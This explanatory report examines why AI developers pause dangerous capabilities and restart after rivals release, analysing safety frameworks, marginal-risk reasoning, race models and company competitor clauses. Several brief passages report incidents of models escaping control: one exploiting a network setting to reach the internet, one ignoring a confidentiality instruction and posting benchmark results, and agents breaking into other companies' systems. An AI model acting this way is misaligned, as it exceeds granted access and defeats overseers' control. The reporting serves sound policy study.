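# Resuming shelved AI capabilities after a competitor's release

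## What it means to shelve an AI capability and to restart it

In 2022 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, trained the first version of its model Claude. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic used the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. A competitor, OpenAI, launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

AI developers sometimes hold back a capability because they judge it dangerous or fear what its release would set off. A hold can mean not training a model at all, stopping the training partway, or keeping a finished model from users. A restart means going ahead with the training, use or release after all. A developer may restart because it has fixed whatever worried it. It may also restart because a rival has released something similar, so that continuing the hold would lose the developer customers while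 protecting the public less than before. If holds usually end for this second reason, the least cautious developer determines when the others go ahead, whatever they have promised.

### From training to release

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which are large sets of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

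Developers train a model's weights in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model processes very large amounts of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Post-training follows. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that earn a reward. The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A developer that stops before reinforcement learning may therefore leave much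 of the ability it is worried about undeveloped.

After training a model, a company tests it, lets its own employees use it, gives access to a few chosen outsiders, and then releases it generally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups these steps, including training, into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests models inside sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, outside people and organisations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and each review is a natural place for a hold to begin. A hold can also begin before any training, or during a training run when something goes wrong.

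The time a model spends inside a company varies widely. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) gives about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, it could establish only that outside testers had the model for three weeks before launch. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on 7 April.

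A delay in releasing a model is a hold only if the developer chose it for reasons of safety or policy. Testing and ordinary product work also delay releases, and companies may keep a model secret for commercial advantage. Stix and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company may come to prefer keeping its best model to itself, because the model can do the work of scarce AI researchers and because competitors then cannot use it. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to be similarly reluctant to release models that speed up AI research. To an outsider, a model withheld for commercial advantage looks much like one withheld out of worry, and the developer's own statements are usually the only evidence that it acted for reasons of safety or policy.

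### Five kinds of hold

Holds differ in how far the model has come when the developer stops, and so in what the developer still has in hand.

| Kind of hold | Weights | Data and code | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained | None for this model, only those of earlier ones | Code from earlier models, perhaps some of the data | People who could run the training |
| Training stopped | A saved but unfinished copy | Everything up to the stopping point | The team that was running the training |
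| Trained but not used | Finished | The full training set-up and test results | The same team, with little experience of the model at work |
| Used only inside the company | Finished and running | The same, with monitoring tools and records of use | Employees who work with the model |
| Open to selected users | Finished and serving outsiders | The same, with safeguards and software for customers | The same, with people who support outside users |

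There are few clear examples of models that a developer never trained, since the developer has nothing to disclose and little reason to announce it. OpenAI provided a near example in August 2026, when it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But reinforcement learning normally starts from a pretrained model, so OpenAI will have had some weights already. A developer that never began pretraining would have much more work left to do.

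Examples of stopped training are easier to find. Besides delaying that largest run, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and got limited internet access, and OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a team can usually resume a stopped run near where it left off.

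A developer can also withdraw a finished model even from its own staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased model that OpenAI pulled back in July 2026 after several incidents. In one, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, gained access to the internet and posted them publicly.

A developer that withdraws a model still has the trained weights. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this point in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). If a company takes a model off its public service, outsiders can no longer misuse it there, and if employees stop using it, the risks of internal use end too. But stopping training does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. METR is concerned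 with theft, but having the weights also makes a restart easier, because the company has already paid for the expensive part and can bring the model back without training anything.

Claude in 2022 is an example of a model that a company uses only internally. A company can cancel a model's release and still let its employees use it every day, and announcements do not always make clear whether a model is still used internally or not used at all. When OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model*.

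Limited access is the mildest kind of hold. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not plan to sell it generally. Its reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and that wide availability would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Access to the first Claude was also limited at first. *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic's launch announcement of 14 March, mentions a closed trial "for the past few months" with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, so Anthropic had already loosened its hold once before the launch.

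In a general release, which goes beyond limited access, the developer either offers the model through its own service or publishes the weights. It can later withdraw the service but not the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as his reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes him as saying, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A rival might therefore reverse its release later, unless it has published the weights.

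### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Many developers have written down in advance when they would hold back, in published policies called safety frameworks. A safety framework ties dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer must have in place. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Several AI companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The abilities that most of them cover are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

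Under OpenAI's framework, the threshold a model reaches can determine whether OpenAI must hold its release or its training. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives people with only a basic technical background real help in creating known threats. It reaches the Critical level if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. At High, OpenAI must hold release until it has adequate safeguards, and it must have suitable security during development. At Critical, it also needs safeguards against harm during development, whether or not it plans a release, so it may have to hold training. This difference began to matter in practice in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments behind the company's new safeguards: early evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the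 Critical level for cyberattacks, and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A safety condition is a requirement of this sort that an organisation sets itself for ending a hold. It makes a hold easier to judge from outside, because observers can compare what the company did with what it said it would do. But the company usually decides for itself whether it has met the condition. It also writes the framework and can change it. For example, METR examined version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but as Delaney and colleagues point out, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. Some frameworks also let the company adjust its requirements in response to what its competitors do.

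### Telling whether a rival caused the restart

The public record usually shows that a developer shelved a capability, a rival released something, and the developer then restarted work, but any link between these events has to be inferred. Three questions help in judging whether there is one.

1. Did the restart follow the rival's release?
2. Did the organisation give the rival as a reason?
3. Had the organisation met its own safety conditions anyway?

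Claude meets the timing test, since ChatGPT came out first. But timing alone is weak evidence in an industry where releases are frequent. Suppose that a developer has four rivals, that each releases a comparable model about once every four months, and that the release dates are independent. The rivals then average one release a month between them. The chance that at least one release falls in the thirty days before a random date is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. For the sixty days before, it is 1 − e⁻², or about 86 per cent. A developer that chose its restart date at random would still, most of the time, seem to have followed a rival. These numbers are only illustrative, and a strict definition of "comparable" would lower them.

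The date a hold ends is not really independent of the dates of rival releases. Leading developers train on similar data with similar methods, and Anthropic has described improvement as a predictable result of more computation. Developers therefore tend to reach the same abilities within months of each other, and tests and safeguards for those abilities are likely to mature at about the same time. A hold that lasts half a year will probably end among rival releases even if nobody at the company is watching them.

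Timing can also mislead in the other direction. A developer that expects a rival to launch next month may restart now to get in first, so the rival causes a restart that comes before its own release. The date of a restart is not always obvious either. Claude's launch in March 2023 came some months after ChatGPT's, but if the start of the closed trial counts as the restart, the two events are much closer together and their order is less certain. A plan recorded before the rival moved and changed afterwards would be better evidence than timing.

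An organisation's own stated reason is more direct evidence, though companies give different reasons to different audiences. On 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had started to release Claude now that the gap between it and the best publicly available systems was smaller. That comes close to naming the rival, as the gap could only have narrowed because others had released better models. The launch announcement six days later gave careful testing with partners as the reason and did not mention a competitor's release. In February 2026, NDTV reported a blunter account that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave on a podcast. He said the company had feared setting off an arms race, but "someone else did", so it could then release its own model. The 8 March statement deserves the most weight, because Anthropic made it at the time and in a document about its strategy. The launch announcement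 was addressed to customers, so its omission of rivals is weak evidence. Amodei's later account agrees with the 8 March statement, but it is a recollection and puts his company in a good light. He has also had doubts about the original decision to hold back, which he called probably right but "not totally clear-cut" in *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME.

Claude's case gives almost no evidence about safety conditions. In March 2023 Anthropic was still only planning to make public commitments that tied model development to safety standards, so there was no published requirement to judge it against. The months of testing with partners may have satisfied some internal standard, or may have been ordinary product preparation. In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI let its paused computing jobs resume one at a time after assessing each, and kept many others paused until it had moved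 them to environments that met its new security standards. Those standards are enough to explain why the work resumed, without reference to a rival.

The case that a rival influenced a restart is strongest when the company resumes work without meeting its own conditions and cites the competitor. If it has met the conditions and also cites the competitor, either could have been enough, and the rival may have moved the date by a few weeks or not at all. A company may also loosen a condition after the rival's release and then truthfully report that it has met it, so the right comparison is with the conditions in force on the day the hold began.

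## Why a rival's release changes the decision

Suppose a developer is holding back a model because outsiders could misuse it, and a competitor then releases a similar one. The held model is as dangerous as it was before, but the release has shown that the capability is feasible, given the developer more to lose by waiting, reduced the harm that a second release seems to add, and weakened the position of the employees who argued for the hold.

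A rival's release shows that a capability is feasible, which matters most to a developer that never trained the model. That developer would have to pay for a full training run that might fail, and the rival's success removes much of that doubt. A developer with finished weights already knows the capability is possible, but it learns from the release that withholding its weights no longer prevents others from having the capability.

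After a rival's release, a developer that keeps waiting may lose existing customers as well as future sales. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies competing for a commercial prize, in which each company's chance of winning depends on how early it reaches a given level of AI compared with the others. With the paper's illustrative figures, each month's lead multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by about 1.08, and a company a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third. In this model, a month's delay reduces the odds by the same proportion whether or not the rival has already reached that level. The release mainly adds certainty, since managers can no longer hope that the rival is further behind than they fear.

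The effect on employees is harder to document. Before the rival moves, those who favour a hold can argue that the company would create a new danger. Afterwards they have to show that it would add to an existing one, and nobody may have measured the increase. Many of them also accept that a company can do little alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down by itself, which a manager could cite as a reason to end a hold.

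### The marginal-risk rule

Researchers call the harm that one more release adds to what is already available its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 report, defines it for open releases as the added risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. A developer that decides on this basis follows a simple rule:

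restart when G > D × [p(with us) − p(without us)]

Here G is the yearly gain from restarting and D is the damage a severe event would do. The two probabilities are the yearly chances of such an event if the developer restarts and if it keeps the capability shelved. A rival's release raises p(without us), which shrinks the difference in brackets, so the developer may restart even though its own model and the possible damage haven't changed. Some companies' safety policies contain clauses based on this reasoning.

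An invented example shows how the rule can mislead a group. A first developer releases a model that creates a 2 per cent yearly risk of an event costing $100 billion. Five others then release similar models. Each adds 0.4 percentage points of risk and judges this negligible compared with the existing 2 per cent. Together they add 2 points, which doubles the total risk to 4 per cent.

Releases that each pass the test can also cause more damage than the value they create together. Each follower adds $400 million a year in expected damage, so each passes if it gains $500 million a year by releasing. But if $300 million of every gain comes from customers who switch from one of the other developers, the five releases create only $1 billion a year of new value and cause $2 billion of expected damage. This assumes that each developer counts all the damage. A company would restart for a much smaller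 gain if most of the loss would fall on others.

The example depends on the 0.4 that followers add. If the six models were perfect substitutes for an attacker, the followers would add nothing and the total would stay at 2 per cent. Followers add risk when they reach new users, charge less, have weaker safeguards or are better at something. Such a small difference is hard to measure, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Without that comparison, a developer cannot tell whether the added risk is 0.4 or zero.

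The developer's choice of baseline also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and it compares the risks of AI models with those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The six invented releases add 4 points against that fixed baseline, but the last of them adds only 0.4 against what was available the day before. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls the danger of the second comparison a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small additions lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. It also notes that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, so total risk need not rise with every release.

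The rule is easiest to abuse when a developer applies it before any rival has released. Suppose two developers each hold a model, and each expects the other to release and calculates that its own release would add only 0.4 percentage points to the risk the other will create anyway. Each prediction comes true only because the other developer reasons the same way, and the two releases raise the risk from zero to 2.4 per cent.

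The expectation can also be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, but when war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and so, in the terms of the rule, that his estimate of p(without us) had been too high.

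### Misuse and accidents

For misuse, the rule is strongest when an equally capable model is freely available. If anyone can download a rival's weights, an attacker who cannot get the shelved model will use the rival's instead. Likewise, a thief gains little by stealing a company's weights if equivalent weights are public.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, in August 2025, it compared the model with rivals' open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best closed models on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Leading open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. Their similar scores lowered the estimated marginal risk of the release, but OpenAI still concluded that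 it could add new capabilities for biological harm.

The rule is weaker when the held model is better than the rival's or easier to reach. If the rival has released its model only to a few selected customers, or behind safeguards that block most dangerous requests, the public does not yet have the capability in any useful sense. If the rival later withdraws its model, p(without us) falls again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that equal them, and lighter checks for those well below. It adds that a comparison on the day of release does not settle how much harm the model could do later, since users modify it and connect it to new tools.

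A rival's release is almost irrelevant to the risk of accidents in a developer's own training. Suppose a training run carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident at each of two companies, and that the chances are independent. If only the rival trains, the probability of at least one accident is 2 per cent. If both train, it is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 per cent. The second company's restart therefore adds 1.96 points, nearly the full risk of its own run, compared with the 0.4 points a follower added in the misuse example. The rival's release doesn't make the second company's run safer unless the rival also publishes safety methods that the company adopts, and hurrying to catch up may make the run more dangerous.

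The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of this kind of danger. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it. Such accidents can happen before any release. If a company paused a training run because of them, then restarted it because a competitor had launched a product, it would be responding to a different concern from the one that led to the pause.

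### What a company does when it knows its rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this kind of competition. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

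A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model then asks how much safety each team chooses in equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its choice alone. The answer depends on what the teams know. They may know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some sample values:

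| Teams | Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it has less reason to try. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.6 means a 40 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means an 80 per cent chance. A rival's release can therefore raise the risk by showing the leader that its lead is smaller than it thought. Full knowledge is the most dangerous condition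 in every row except the last, where enmity and μ are both low and knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous.

This model has one race, one winner and one choice of safety, but AI companies release systems repeatedly and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and reaches a different conclusion about information. In its model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. When the more capable company is ahead of the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

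The outcome depends on the size of that risk relative to the commercial reward for development. Let α be the rate at which a company's own development raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. Below a risk of (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start level at the threshold cannot keep up permanent restraint. Above (1 − g)α, constant racing by both is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either racing or restraint can last, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range in which a leader slows down while its rival races regardless. The leader earns only about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough to make a profit-maximising company race.

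Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a company can develop for a time L before its rival sees the results, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival reacts. With g at one half, six months of secrecy gives a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. In the middle range, restraint usually survives only if the delay is short enough, and it breaks down when one company discovers, for example through a surprise release, that the other has been racing. Knowledge is dangerous in the 2013 model because a team can only use it to decide how many safety precautions to skip. In the 2026 model, companies can retaliate, so they are less inclined to race if they expect to be seen. The assumption that companies can retaliate fits AI companies better because they watch each other over many releases, but neither paper tests its result against data.

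Fudenberg and Koh also assume that risk depends only on the more capable company. When one company is behind, it develops at full speed until it catches up, and its catching up adds no danger. This builds the marginal-risk argument into the model, and it suits misuse much better than training accidents. Gan makes the opposite assumption, that each company's research contributes its own share of the risk. His companies accept another month's delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk by at least

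Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies and his other figures, this comes to 8.3 per cent a month. A common rule that bound all three would accept the delay for 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize, which no company can win by waiting but which somebody wins in any case.

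Some models of this kind do not end in a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing countries, where a country that loses safely still receives 1 − W, and W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W is small, the loser gives up little, and self-interest can favour a moratorium. Gan similarly finds that racing slows sharply when the prize depends less on arriving early. How much a company would lose by releasing second is therefore one of the main facts to establish about any hold.

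### Why the least cautious developer sets the date

These models assume that companies pursue their own interests. The unilateralist's curse shows that holds would tend to end too early even if every developer cared only about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues imagine N agents, each able to take some action that affects everyone. The action has a true value, which nobody knows. Each agent estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, the probability that at least one acts is

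P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that acts whenever its estimate is positive will wrongly act 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. The chance rises even if no agent is reckless or biased, because the most optimistic agent's judgement is enough for the action to go ahead.

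The same reasoning applies to release dates. Suppose five developers hold the same capability, and each independently picks a release date within the next 24 months, with every date equally likely. The average date is 12 months away, but the earliest is, on average, only four months away. If the other four developers then apply the marginal-risk rule, they have a reason to bring their own dates forward, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the date for all of them.

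A joint hold has the same weakness, since it needs everyone's participation and any one member can spoil it.

The curse also makes a rival's release weak evidence that a capability is safe, even if the rival is competent and examined it first. The first company to release is likely to be the one that most overestimated the capability's safety. The following months provide better evidence, because developers can see whether the feared harm is happening. Waiting for that evidence before restarting is more defensible than restarting the same week.

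Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by sharing their information, holding a vote, or demanding a stronger case before they act. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents and 1 when there are four, instead of acting on any estimate above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as affecting every kind of agent, when those who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid it. That is correct, and the higher thresholds in the original paper make the same allowance. An AI company would have to estimate how many rivals have the capability and discount its own judgement to match, even though it has a commercial interest in not doing so.

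Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom a rule of conformity would have stopped. The paper concedes this, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on it. The original paper replies that successes may simply be better remembered, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. Competing AI companies face no such discouragement. A more important weakness here is that the model treats errors as independent, when developers who train similar models and read the same research will often make the same mistakes. Shared errors make it less likely that one developer will act alone, but they also make it less useful for developers to compare their judgments.

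### The case for restarting

The strongest argument for ending a hold is that a careful company has more influence while it remains among the leaders. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company develops safety methods that others can adopt, publishes its risk analyses, and shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success. For example, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. In his September essay, Amodei adds that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

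Amodei also admits that while a leading company has more influence over others, being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei accepts in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from there. If so, a company that is holding back a capability can let a rival release first, wait some months before following, and still influence others. The argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier much more than it supports matching each release.

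The evidence for this influence comes mainly from a chief executive describing his own company's strategy. Any company that believes itself the safest can also make the same argument, and several may believe this at once. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players, calls this problem the "Saviour's Trap". A player who expects to be safer than its rival sees an extra benefit in winning. Unequal spending on safety research can produce the same effect, so the belief may be well founded. But if both players reason this way, each treats the other's progress as a reason to speed up.

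Defenders may also need the withheld model. A system that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who repair them, and Amodei expects AI to be among the best protections against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a model to compare a public release with one that gives the newest system to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind. When both sides received each new system together, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defenders' overall position hardly changed. That position depended on the gap between the two sides rather than the absolute level of capability. The figures are only illustrative because the inputs were estimates from a panel of language models, but they favour limited access for defenders over general release.

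The argument that defenders need the withheld model is also hard to reconcile with the claim that one more release adds little harm. If the rival's model is just as good, defenders can use that one, and releasing the withheld model adds little protection or danger. If the withheld model is better, defenders may need it, but attackers would gain from it too. A company that says its release will help defenders a lot without helping attackers has to explain why, for example by showing that it can control who gets access.

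Finally, a company may argue that holding alone is futile because its rivals will carry on regardless. Gan's model suggests that a lone hold would achieve, very roughly, a quarter of the risk reduction of a common rule. In his main scenario, three racing companies face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule would lower to 6 per cent. If one company cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. Most of the remaining benefit depends on changing the incentives for everyone. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and with a smaller commercial prize the rivals could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

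## What company safety policies allow when a rival goes first

Some companies have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety frameworks as a competitor clause, which lets them change their requirements because of what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and protects it less well than OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI reasons that such a model could raise the risk of severe harm to the world and limit how far its own safeguards can reduce that risk. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on four conditions:

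1. It has "rigorously" confirmed what the rival did.
2. It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

### What OpenAI's conditions leave open

Suppose OpenAI is holding back a model with High capability in biology because its filters for dangerous requests are not ready. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no filters. OpenAI could confirm the model's capability and lack of filters by downloading and testing it. If the rival instead offered the model through its own service, OpenAI could test how often the model refused dangerous requests. It would learn much less about how the rival monitors accounts or screens customers, both of which OpenAI counts as safeguards.

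OpenAI would have even less evidence if the rival had trained a model without releasing it. The framework covers that case too, although the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. The clause does not specify what evidence would be enough or require anyone outside the company to check it.

The second condition depends on the word "meaningfully". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no figure for an acceptable increase in the risk. Companies could disagree about whether the 0.4 percentage points that each follower added in the earlier example are meaningful. OpenAI also does not say whether it would count the risk from further releases that its own change might prompt.

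Outsiders can more easily check whether OpenAI has acknowledged a change. But the clause sets no notice period, so OpenAI could announce the change on the day it releases the model, too late for outsiders to influence the decision.

The fourth condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that level depends on the rival's safeguards. Almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective than downloadable weights with no filters. If several companies had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The second condition might prevent this, but each company would assess only the risk it adds itself.

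The clause does not specify who makes these judgements. Normally an internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's executives, who also have to answer for lost customers, make the final decision to accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other developers have protected their models. If the group accepted weaker safeguards for this reason, OpenAI might not regard that as a change in its requirements, in which case the four conditions would not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so part of the comparison might still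 become public. This comparison probably matters more than the clause because it is part of the group's ordinary review.

The clause is least suited to accidents in training. It covers Critical models, but in April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards these would need during development, and its rule was to halt development until it had. A rival's model does not make OpenAI's own training safer, so a strict reading of the second condition would rule out most loosening of safeguards against training accidents. However, the clause does not distinguish these from safeguards against misuse.

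### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise covered deployment as well as development, and versions 2.0 to 2.2 kept it, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. An earlier footnote dealt with rivals, but the main promise did not depend on what they did.

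Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that arrangement. Anthropic explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

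Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for models that could help novices make known weapons. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse the model or steal its weights. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself.

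An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model because of how it compares with its competitors. These promises concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. They leave one combination without a promise:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
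| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until Anthropic matches or exceeds those competitors' overall risk reduction |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |

A rival's release can therefore end the first promise immediately, because Anthropic has to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second promise replaces it only if the rival and everyone else near the frontier are careful. Otherwise, neither applies. If five competitors each independently have a 90 per cent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five can is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

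Uncertainty also weakens both promises. Each requires clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If it cannot tell whether a rival is close, or how well the rival has contained the risk, it has not promised to delay.

Anthropic keeps some requirements whatever its rivals do. For models that could help novices make known weapons, these include filters on dangerous requests, controls on which users may bypass them, and security for the weights. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how much the comparison mattered to the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and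 what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

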